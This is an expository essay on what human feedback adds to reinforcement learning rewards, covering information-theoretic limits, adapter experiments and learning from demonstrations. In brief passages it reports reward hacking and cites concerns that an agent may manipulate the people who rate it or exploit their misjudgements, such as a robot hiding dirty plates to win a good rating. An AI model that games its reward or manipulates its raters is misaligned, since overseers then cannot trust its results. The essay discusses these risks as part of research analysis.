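# What human feedback tells a reinforcement learner that rewards do not: tactics, expertise and specification

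## Rewards, human feedback and the three things a person can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and answer questions. People often supplement the reward by showing the program how to do the task, grading its attempts, or picking the better of two attempts. How much this feedback matters depends on what information it carries and whether the reward could have supplied it.

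### Learning from a reward

The program that learns is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives a reward of +1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, and zero the rest of the time.

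One run of the agent at a task from start to end is an *attempt* (researchers also write *episode* or *rollout*). The sum of the rewards in an attempt is its *return*. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions: for every state, it gives each available action a probability. Write π for the policy, θ for the adjustable numbers inside it (the weights, if it is a neural network) and τ for one attempt. The quantity that training tries to increase is then the expected return:

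$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right], \qquad R(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

The expected return is the average return over a great many attempts with the same policy. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, it is the *pass rate*, the probability p that one attempt succeeds.

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich illustrate reinforcement learning with a person who walks around an unfamiliar place looking for phone reception. The signal bars show how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk next, so the person has to keep moving and comparing. In supervised learning, someone would instead provide example places with the best spot in each already marked.

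A policy-gradient method turns such readings into better behaviour. It runs the current policy for a batch of attempts, adds up the return of each, and then adjusts θ so that the actions in an attempt become more probable in proportion to that attempt's return. Then it repeats the whole cycle with the new policy. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* derives the rule behind the adjustment:

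$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

Moving θ along the gradient of the logarithm makes action a_t more likely in state s_t, and the return sets how far to move. The environment's workings drop out of the derivation because they do not depend on θ, so the method can learn from attempts and their returns without a model of the environment.

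This method does not separate good actions from bad ones within a single attempt. If a successful attempt took forty actions and three were mistakes, all forty become more likely, and only averaging over many attempts corrects for the mistakes. Two standard refinements help. One credits each action only with the rewards that came after it. The other subtracts a *baseline*, usually the policy's average return from that state, so that an attempt that returns less than the baseline makes its actions less likely. Both reduce the noise in the update without changing its average direction. In the simple version above, if every attempt in the batch returns zero, the update is also zero.

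### Tactics, expertise and specification

A robot learning to clear a dinner table might get a single reward at the end of each attempt, 1 if the table is empty and 0 if it is not. A person in the room knows much that this reward leaves out.

Some human feedback is *tactics*, information about which actions lead to success. A person might tell the robot to scrape the plates before stacking them, to take the glasses early because a spilled one soaks everything else, and to lift a wide dish from both sides. Each piece of advice raises the chance of earning the reward of 1, so the robot could eventually discover it on its own.

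*Expertise* is the knowledge that lets a person judge an unfinished or failed attempt and say what is wrong with it. The robot has stacked eight plates on a small bowl. Nothing has fallen and no reward has arrived, but anyone who has cleared a table can see that the stack will fall and that the problem is the bowl, not the grip. A person can have this knowledge without being able to do the task well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the example of a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful comments. The opposite is just as common. Barto and Dietterich observe that people do many things easily but cannot explain how.

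*Specification* is information about what counts as success. For example, a person can tell the robot that one of the guests is still drinking, that the newspaper at the end of the table is not rubbish, or whether finishing a minute sooner is worth chipping a plate. Without this information in the reward, a robot that sweeps everything into a bin bag still earns its 1. Designers who try to write such details into the reward soon have to assign values to odd events. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier remark about how hard it is to put a sensible dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork.

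One test for sorting advice is whether following it would raise the return while the reward stays fixed. Good tactics would raise it, but the test does not apply to a specification, which changes the reward itself. Expertise differs from tactics mainly in that it needs an attempt to correct, whereas a person can offer tactics before the robot has moved. The two can overlap, since "the bowl goes on top" corrects this stack and is also a tactic for the next one.

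Specification is more clearly distinct from tactics and expertise, and Sutton and Barto insist on the distinction. They write that the reward should convey what the designers want achieved, not how to achieve it. Their example is a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. They recommend putting knowledge about how to achieve the goal elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy.

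People can pass such knowledge on in several ways. A *demonstration* is a record of a person, or another expert, doing the task. A *rating* scores one attempt, a *comparison* states which of two attempts is better, and a *written critique* comments on an attempt in ordinary language. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of feedback methods for language models, describes the trade-offs. People who rate outputs one at a time have trouble separating outputs of similar quality. Comparisons reveal little about the reasons for a choice. A critique gives the reasons but takes about three times as long as a comparison, and converting it into a score discards most of the extra content. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a correct but redundant answer and a compact one full of typing errors, which might both score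 0.8.

One channel can carry more than one kind of information, and the recording does not show which kind is present. Suppose a person demonstrates table-clearing and leaves one glass until last. This may be a tactic, because tall glasses are awkward to carry, or specification, because a guest had not finished. A comparison is ambiguous in the same way, since the person may have preferred an attempt because its stack was steadier or because it spared the newspaper. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to extract the specification by searching for a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are the best choices. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that demonstrations do not in general identify the reward robustly, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

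Researchers' formal definitions reflect this mixture. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as optimal under the demonstrator's own internal reward function, so it conveys both a goal and a method. The paper defines a *correction* as a change that improves one particular imperfect attempt, which is about as close as the formal literature comes to expertise in the sense used here. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), corrections also tend to be smaller, covering a few steps where a demonstration may span an entire attempt.

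### Two senses of "cannot"

The sentence "a reward cannot teach that" can mean two things. It may mean *cannot in practice*, because the learner could eventually get the information from the reward but would need too many resources to do so. Or it may mean *cannot in principle*, because no amount of experience with the environment would reveal the information.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari video game that Zhang and colleagues use as their running example, illustrates the practical sense. The agent receives the screen image, chooses a move, and scores points only very rarely, so researchers call the reward *sparse*. The score does separate good play from bad, and an agent that tried enough sequences of moves would eventually find some that score points, but the number of attempts required is the obstacle. The same is true of all tactics, as long as success triggers the reward, and of most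 expertise. For example, the judgement that a stack will topple is a prediction that the agent can check by seeing whether the stack falls.

Specification fails in the other sense. A reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, and a reward function. Abel and colleagues remove the reward function and treat what remains as the environment. Clearing a table and laying one involve the same plates, arm and physics, so the two tasks have the same environment. An agent could explore that environment indefinitely, learn exactly how plates behave, and still have no reason to prefer a bare table to a laid one.

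A room with people in it contains evidence about goals, such as diners' complaints and notes from hosts. But that evidence still comes from people, and the agent still needs some reason to count a complaint as bad.

Much disagreement comes from confusing what people add about tactics with what they add about specification. Zhang and colleagues recount that a program which learned the board game Go from scratch outperformed an earlier one that had first imitated human experts. This result refutes the claim that tactics must, in principle, come from people. It doesn't show that people are unnecessary for specification, because the rules of Go already define winning. Similarly, the difficulty of writing down a reward for good prose is not evidence that rewards are poor at teaching tactics.

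### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single number that the agent receives. If this *reward hypothesis* is right, a reward can express any goal, and people may seem to have nothing left to add to the specification.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the claim requires. They begin with preferences over *histories*, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward which depends only on the latest step can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical conditions of rational choice:

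- any two options are comparable;
- preferences do not run in circles;
- mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not reverse it;
- for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth axiom is their own. Roughly, adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

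Many natural goals break these conditions. Clearing the table as fast as possible while keeping average breakages under a limit is a constrained objective, and Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate the third and fourth conditions in the list. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no single-number, step-by-step reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, tasks that call for caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Abel and colleagues give a small counterexample. Applied to the table, it requires the agent to use a different hand for each side, though either hand can take either side. A reward that scores each step separately cannot make exactly those two policies the best ones. Some of these failures can be repaired, for instance by adding a memory of earlier steps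 to the state.

The dispute is about how much a number can express, and its outcome has no bearing on who chooses the number. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues starts with someone's preferences and derives a reward function from them. It also holds when the preferences belong to a designer rather than the agent. Abel and colleagues make the same division. Alice, the designer, first decides what the task is and then picks a reward that conveys it to Bob, the learning agent. Reward addresses only the second step, so even if the hypothesis were true without exception, Alice would still have to decide what the task is.

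### The argument in four premises

The case for human feedback rests on four premises.

1. One outcome reward carries little information, and it carries least when the agent is weak. A pass or a fail is at most one yes-or-no answer, and an agent that nearly always fails learns next to nothing from failing again.
2. Blind search for a long strategy can cost exponentially many attempts, because every further step that has to be right multiplies the number of sequences to try.
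3. People hold tactics and expertise that they can pass on cheaply.
4. The environment does not fix the goal, so people must.

The first three premises concern what a reward cannot do in practice. Premises 1 and 2 address the resources needed to learn from the reward, premise 3 addresses those needed to learn from a person, and the case for human help depends on the difference. That case is weaker where attempts use almost no resources, or where nobody knows how to do the task. An alternative to human help is *reward shaping*, where designers add extra reward for intermediate progress. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that shaping often makes *reward hacking* more likely, in which the agent scores well without doing what the designers intended. Premise 4 concerns what a reward cannot do in principle, and a reader could accept it while rejecting the other three.

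Current practice with language models roughly follows this division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training on text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow requests and format its answers. Preference tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards covers domains where results can be checked. Developers therefore use human judgement mostly where no automatic check captures the goal, which is consistent with premise 4.

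Many researchers hold that human preferences can serve as the objective. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the goal. People compare attempts, a network called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent maximises the network's output.

The argument has a gap at the word "therefore". Premise 4 establishes that the goal has to come from people, but not that a quick choice between two attempts records the goal correctly, or that the record stays reliable once an agent is optimising against it. If the person making the comparisons sees only a photograph of the finished table, the robot that shoved the dirty plates into a cupboard will be rated highly. Kaufmann and colleagues list two worries from the debate: the agent may have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier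 to satisfy, and it may learn to exploit errors in their judgement. The further claim needs a separate defence because it could be false even if all four premises are true.

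## How much an agent can learn from one reward

Premise 1 is that one outcome reward carries little information, and carries least when the agent is weak. Information theory makes this claim precise. A message that had probability q before it arrived carries −log₂ q *bits*, so less probable messages carry more information. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a result with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries ten.

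### The information in a pass or a fail

Suppose that an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and that the environment reports only pass or fail. A pass carries −log₂ p bits and arrives a fraction p of the time. A fail carries −log₂(1 − p) bits and arrives the rest of the time. The average over both outcomes is the *entropy* of the verdict:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

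If an agent samples the right answer with probability p, a verdict of right or wrong gives it at most H(p) bits on average, where H is the binary entropy. This limit holds for any learning method. If someone instead tells the agent the right answer, that message carries −log₂ p bits.

Take a language model that must produce one *token* (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000, and that has learned nothing yet, so every token is equally likely. Its pass rate is 1/100,000. The right token, once revealed, carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. The verdict on a guess carries far less:

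$$H(0.00001) \approx 0.00001 \times 16.6 + 0.99999 \times 0.0000144 \approx 0.00018 \text{ bits}$$

The label therefore carries about 92,000 times as much information as the verdict. Most of the little information a verdict carries on average comes from the rare pass, and a model guessing at random needs about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of seeing one. At a pass rate of one half, the label and the verdict each carry one bit.

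| Pass rate p | Bits in the right answer, −log₂ p | Average bits in a pass/fail verdict, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1/1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1/100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1/10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9/10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The table compares the surprise of one particular label, the one the agent already favoured, with the average surprise over both possible verdicts. Because of this common mistake, the verdict seems to carry more information than the right answer in the last row, where the pass rate is 9/10. It can't, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out whether the guess was correct.

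A fair comparison uses the average information from both a label and a verdict. If each possible answer i has probability pᵢ, a label carries −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits on average. With three answers at 60%, 30% and 10%, a label carries 1.30 bits, while a verdict on whether the most likely answer is right carries 0.97. With only two possible answers, a verdict of "wrong" reveals the right one, so the label and the verdict carry the same amount at every pass rate.

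This correction removes the reward's apparent advantage at high pass rates. It doesn't change the vocabulary example, where all 100,000 labels are equally likely and the average is already 16.6 bits. A label is valuable because it rules out many wrong answers, while a fail rules out only one.

### Bits per token of computation

An attempt can also take much more computation than a labelled example. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with *pre-training*, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Each token serves as a label. Ord estimates that it carries at most 16 bits of information at the very start of training and about 3 bits for most of it, when the preceding words already make the next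 one fairly predictable.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole chain of reasoning before it receives a reward. Ord estimates that attempts at hard mathematics problems in 2025 used more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that each attempt uses a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

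Ord cautions that the figure compares upper limits, and a model may learn less in either case. A reward that scores partial success could carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also notes that some bits are less valuable than others. For example, the pre-training total includes the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards, which hardly anyone needs a model to learn.

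A further step in the usual argument is weaker because it assumes that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation. Measured scaling laws do not establish this, since they mostly describe how a model's prediction error falls as computation grows. Under this assumption, an agent that climbs from a pass rate of 1/100,000 to near-certainty spends four-fifths of its training below 1/10, where a verdict provides less than half a bit of information. One could equally assume that every tenfold cut in the *failure* rate takes the same amount of computation. The agent would then use most of its computation above a 90% pass rate, where verdicts are also uninformative because nearly all of them are passes.

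### Keeping the pass rate near one half

The verdict is most informative at a pass rate of one half, so designers can try to keep the agent there. *Self-play* does this automatically in two-sided games. The agent plays against a copy of itself that improves whenever it does, so each side keeps winning about half the time. With a *curriculum*, designers adjust the difficulty by hand, starting with easy tasks and adding harder ones as the agent improves. The pass rate doesn't have to be exactly one half under either method, since H(p) stays above 0.46 bits between 10% and 90%.

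The same arithmetic applies to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that many developers use for language models. The model writes several answers to one question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With eight answers and a pass rate of p, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% at a pass rate of one half, 8% at 1/100, and less than one in ten thousand at 1/100,000.

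Some training methods therefore drop the uninformative questions. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, used a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which filters out every question whose answers all receive the same reward. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

The best pass rate to target may, however, be below one half. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) cites evidence that, when developers can afford only a fixed number of annotated examples, GRPO improves a model most if those examples are ones it finds difficult. Entropy is the same at pass rates of 10% and 90%, but a model has more to gain on a problem it usually fails.

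Self-play needs an opponent, and a task like setting a dinner table has none. A curriculum needs a person or program to supply easier versions of the task and order them.

### What experiments with small adapters show

If rewards deliver few bits, the changes they make to a model should fit in a small number of weights. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the model's original weights stay frozen. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model uses W + γBA in place of each original weight matrix W. Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the *rank*. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so adapting a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix means training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

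Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) begins from an upper bound on what one attempt can teach. A policy-gradient update has the form G = S·A. The vector S is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, and the single number A is the *advantage*, the attempt's return minus a baseline. Once the history of training is fixed, S depends on the attempt and the policy but not on the unknown reward function R. Everything the update reveals about R therefore passes through A:

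$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

The left side is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits of information the update contains about the reward function, and B is the number of distinct values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is one bit, even if the update changes billions of weights.

In an actual run, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers to each. That makes about 320,000 attempts, each providing at most one bit. A rank-1 adapter for that model has about three million adjustable numbers, nearly ten times the number of bits. In sweeps over learning rates, the adapter reached the same peak accuracy as *full fine-tuning*, which adjusts every weight. A larger experiment with Qwen3 8B on harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for adapters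 of different sizes and for full fine-tuning.

In supervised training, however, each token is a label, and low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning as the training data outgrew their capacity. This contrast is the best part of the evidence because it shows that the small adapters had a limit that reinforcement learning did not reach.

The researchers also applied the count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. Training took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That is 5.3 million attempts, which provide at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, but its experiments did not test this.

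The experiments show that, on mathematics problems and with models that already have some ability, very small changes to the model are enough to capture the gains from reinforcement learning. They suggest, but do not prove, that this is because the reward carries little information. A small adapter could also be enough because the improvement itself is simple.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take this second explanation seriously. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train only thirteen parameters, totalling 26 bytes, or 208 bits. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers to each, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The rewards could therefore have supplied up to 90,000 bits, hundreds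 of times what the thirteen parameters could hold. So the change that produced most of the improvement must have been small, however much information the rewards carried.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge it needed, and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They add that their findings cover only mathematics. With such tiny adapters, Llama models improved much less than Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems.

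Yin and colleagues, however, report that rank-1 adapters severely limited reasoning. They compared more than a dozen methods on models that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers. In their main comparison, at rank 32, ordinary LoRA averaged 42.5% across six mathematics tests, against 44.9% for full fine-tuning and 40.5% with no further training. They used the same learning rate for every method, whereas Thinking Machines Lab tuned the rate separately and found that the best one for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning. The shared rate could therefore account for some of LoRA's shortfall. Yin and colleagues also found that DoRA, an adapter that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, did better than full fine-tuning, at 46.6%. DoRA trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so its advantage cannot come from greater capacity.

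Kazakov and Javat found that larger adapters can do much worse than small ones. On a hard mathematics set, a rank-1 adapter for Qwen3 8B reached 79.3%, against 77.3% for full fine-tuning, a gap well within the variation between repeated runs. Accuracy held up fairly well up to rank 64, then collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse at rank 128 with the same model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of training settings, such as batch size and the learning-rate schedule. If raising the rank can make training fail, then success at low rank partly reflects how stable the training is.

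*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that low-rank adapters may succeed partly because they keep the model close to what it could already do. In a highly simplified setting, it proves a limit on how far the policy can drift from its starting point, and the limit is tighter at lower ranks. In short experiments with models of one to three billion weights, the policy also drifted more at higher ranks.

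### What an agent can learn besides the reward

The one-bit limit applies to what an agent can learn about the reward function, not to what it can learn about its surroundings. When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it writes nearly everything in the attempt itself, so the verdict is almost the only information it gets from outside. A robot clearing a table gets much more. If its stack collapses, the reward is zero, but the camera has recorded which plate slipped, which way it slid and how far the bowl tipped.

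In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent uses such recordings to learn to predict what it will observe after each action. This gives it a label at every step, even when the attempt fails. It can then use its predictions to compare plans before trying them. Thinking Machines Lab accordingly describes one bit per attempt as a limit that may apply only to policy-gradient methods, not to reinforcement learning in general. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats data-efficient learning as deciding what information to seek, how to seek it and what to retain, which assumes that the reward is not the only thing worth learning from.

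This objection narrows premise 1. An agent that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from the verdict, but it may learn a good deal from what happened during the attempt. In the same way, someone who fails a driving test usually learns more from the drive than from the word "fail". Written critiques give more information than a verdict for a similar reason.

But many observations are irrelevant. An agent can gain many bits of information by learning to predict the pattern on the tablecloth without gaining any skill. Observations also don't specify the goal, even if the robot learns very well how plates fall.

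### Few bits, aimed at the task

Another objection is that the count is correct but unimportant, because reinforcement learning improves language models much faster than such uninformative rewards would suggest. In one of Kazakov and Javat's runs, Qwen3 8B reached 65.8% on the hard mathematics set after only 168 updates, using an adapter with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the full model.

The proposed explanation is that a reward carries few bits, but all of them concern whether the model solved the problem. Pre-training spreads its information over everything that helps to predict text, including spelling, names, dates and turns of phrase, and only a small part of it bears on whether a model can solve a given kind of problem. A strong pre-trained model may already produce good solutions some of the time, in which case a small amount of information is enough to make it produce them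 more often.

Morris and colleagues tested something close to this by training the same model on worked solutions, with no reward, using the same tiny adapters. With thirteen adjustable numbers it reached 83%, against 91% with reinforcement learning. With 120 it reached 84%, against 95%. They reason that a worked solution does not indicate which of its features matter, so the model has to use capacity on incidental wording as well as on the method. In reinforcement learning, useful features correlate with high rewards over many attempts, and the rest average out. They note that results might differ if the model trained on its own worked solutions instead of ones from outside.

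A demonstration may contain many more bits than a verdict, but some of them record the demonstrator's habits. Someone who shows a robot how to clear a table also shows it which hand they favour and where they stood. Comparing 16.6 bits for a label with 0.00018 for a reward is fair for a single token, because the label contains nothing superfluous. For long demonstrations, such a comparison overstates how much more they teach than rewards do, by an amount that nobody has measured in general.

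Because rewards give information about specific tasks, what an agent learns from them can also be narrow. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks it trains and little improvement elsewhere. He points to the agents that the AI company DeepMind trained on Atari games, for which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. The information is also specific to what the reward measures, so it helps only if the reward measures the right thing.

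### Starting far from success

Even if a reward accurately reflects the goal, an agent never receives it if its first policy always fails. The scarcity in premise 1 therefore matters most for an agent that starts far from success.

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compares two rewards for training a small language model to sort words into categories. The first rewarded only exact matches, which were so rare that the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 attempts, while the policy swung between near-certainty and near-randomness without improving. The second gave graded credit for answers close in meaning, and its average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the graded one counts near misses, but only the graded reward produced steady learning.

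Kazakov and Javat's results with weaker models also fit the pattern that the arithmetic predicts. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B never exceeded 4% on the hard mathematics set, while the same training procedure brought Qwen3 8B to around 80%. Qwen was pre-trained on more than twice as much text, though the three models also differ in other ways. On an easier set of problems, Llama reached about 30%. Scores would be lower on a harder test in any case, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the starting pass rate.

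Pre-training on text that people wrote is the main way to raise a language model's pass rate above zero. On many tasks, it raises the rate enough for verdicts to become informative. The rapid gains from reinforcement learning that follow are evidence that a few bits of reward can improve a model substantially once it is close to success, but not that the reward could have brought it that close.

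## Tactics: finding a strategy by trial and error or being shown one

An agent has to succeed at least once before it can learn from success. Premise 2 is that the first success can take exponentially many attempts if it comes only at the end of a long strategy. Premise 3, as applied to tactics, is that a person can easily supply such a strategy. The evidence mostly supports both premises, but whether the number of attempts is exponential depends on how the agent learns as well as on the task, and an agent that has seen a good strategy may still need an enormous amount of practice.

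### The blind cliff walk

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates the premise with a toy problem, the blind cliff walk. An agent has to cross a path of N positions. At each position, one action moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. Knowing the safe action at one position does not help at the next, and the only reward comes at the far end.

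An agent that acts at random gets across with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N attempts on average to earn its first reward, and each extra position doubles that number. With N = 20, the average is 1,048,576 attempts, or about 2.1 million steps, since most attempts end after a step or two. A simple policy-gradient method learns nothing before the first success, so until then its millionth attempt is no more likely to succeed than its first.

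Now suppose the agent has a recording of one successful crossing and can start an attempt from any point in it. It begins at the last position, where a single action separates it from the reward. Once it has learned that action, it starts one position earlier, and so on back to the beginning. At each new starting point it has one new action to find and already knows the rest. From k steps before the end, it will on average fall once, which costs one step, and then cross in k steps. If one success is enough to learn an action, the expected total is:

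$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} (k+1) = \frac{N(N+3)}{2}$$

With N = 20 this comes to 230 steps, spread over about 40 attempts. A real learner takes longer because it needs several successes to learn each action, but the number of steps still grows in proportion to N² (400 when N = 20), not 2^N. Salimans and Chen measured both growth rates with a standard policy-gradient optimizer. At N = 40, an agent that always starts from the beginning needs about a trillion attempts, while the backward method needs 860 steps under the same simple assumption.

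The expected number of attempts doubles with each position because the agent has only a one-in-two chance of guessing each action correctly. If it picks the right action with probability q at each step, it completes an N-step task with probability q^N. A pre-trained language model usually has a much higher q, but the number of attempts it needs still grows exponentially with the length of the task. At q = 0.9, about one in eight attempts at a 20-step task succeeds, compared with about one in 38,000 at a 100-step task.

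The difficulty of finding a strategy by trial and error depends on the distance between rewards, not the length of the whole task. With a small reward at every fifth position, the agent would need about 32 attempts to cross each stretch for the first time, or about 128 for all four, provided it remembered each stretch before starting the next. Reward shaping is appealing for this reason, but it requires designers to know which positions deserve a reward.

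### When search has to be exponential

The cliff walk makes search look harder than it is. The agent can tell the positions apart, so it could remember where it fell and take the other action next time. It would then fall at most twenty times and get across by the twenty-first attempt, without a demonstration. A learner that changes its behaviour only when a reward arrives would need exponentially many attempts.

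Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formal version of this point. Li studies *policy learning*, in which the learner looks for the best of a set of candidate policies without assuming that any of them is optimal for the task. In some environments, every policy learning method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Methods that also estimate how valuable each state is can use the structure of those environments to avoid this exponential growth. Li describes this as a proof of the folk belief that policy learning methods cannot explore.

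Other tasks are too hard for every kind of learner. One example is a maze in which each fork leads left or right, every route ends in a different room, and the agent finds out how good a room is only by entering it. With twenty forks on each route, there are 1,048,576 rooms. Remembering the bad rooms hardly helps, because their locations don't indicate where the good one is.

*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) proves that in mazes of this kind, any reinforcement learning algorithm has at most a two-thirds chance of finding a nearly optimal policy until it has made on the order of 2^H attempts, where H is the number of steps in an attempt. A learner with one recording of an expert's route needs only on the order of H attempts, even if the recording shows what the expert saw but not the actions taken. At each fork the learner can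 try one direction, check whether the next place matches the recording, and switch if it doesn't.

An earlier proof, in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017), gives the learner more help. At any state, the learner can find out how much total loss would follow each action if an expert took over immediately afterwards. At each fork in a maze, this information rules out half of what remains. The proof compares *regret*, the learner's total shortfall against the expert over training. For a maze with S states and n attempts, the regret of any reinforcement learning algorithm is at least on the order of √(Sn). With the expert information, it is at most on the order of ln S. For a maze of twenty forks, S is about 2.1 million and ln S is about 15.

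Both proofs rely on mazes designed to be as uninformative as possible. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2019 paper and add that it is standard for such results. For decision problems in general, the 2017 paper compares the best guarantees for each approach and finds a gap of roughly √(HAS), where A is the number of actions. That gap can be large, but it isn't exponential. Everyday tasks also have regularities that a maze lacks. A robot that learns at one table that wet glasses slip doesn't have to relearn it at every other table. The theorems therefore show that a demonstration can save exponentially many attempts, but they don't establish how often it does.

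### One demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is structured somewhat like the cliff walk. To reach the first key, the player has to go down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. The chance of doing all this by luck is the product of the chances of doing each part, and Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

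They recorded a single demonstration that scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. They were novices and needed a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Expert players score more than ten times as much without one. The agent then learned backwards from near the end of the recording, as in the cliff walk. The training program moved the starting point earlier whenever at least 20% of attempts equalled or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game. The agent's only reward was the game score, so it got no extra reward for copying the demonstrator's moves.

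The finished agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It picked up more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a certain time, a feature Salimans and Chen had not known about. The best earlier result in their comparison was 41,098, from an agent that learned from YouTube videos. The best agent that used no demonstration had reached 6,600, although later agents solved the game without one.

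Training took about 50 billion frames, on 128 graphics processors over two weeks. At the console's 60 frames a second, that is at least 26 years of play to match a recording of about 15 minutes. The demonstration had removed the search problem, since there was always a reward within reach, but the agent still had to practise, partly because it could hardly ever return to exactly the states in the recording. It ran at a different frame rate from the demonstrator and chose its actions partly at random, so it had to learn what to do in many similar situations.

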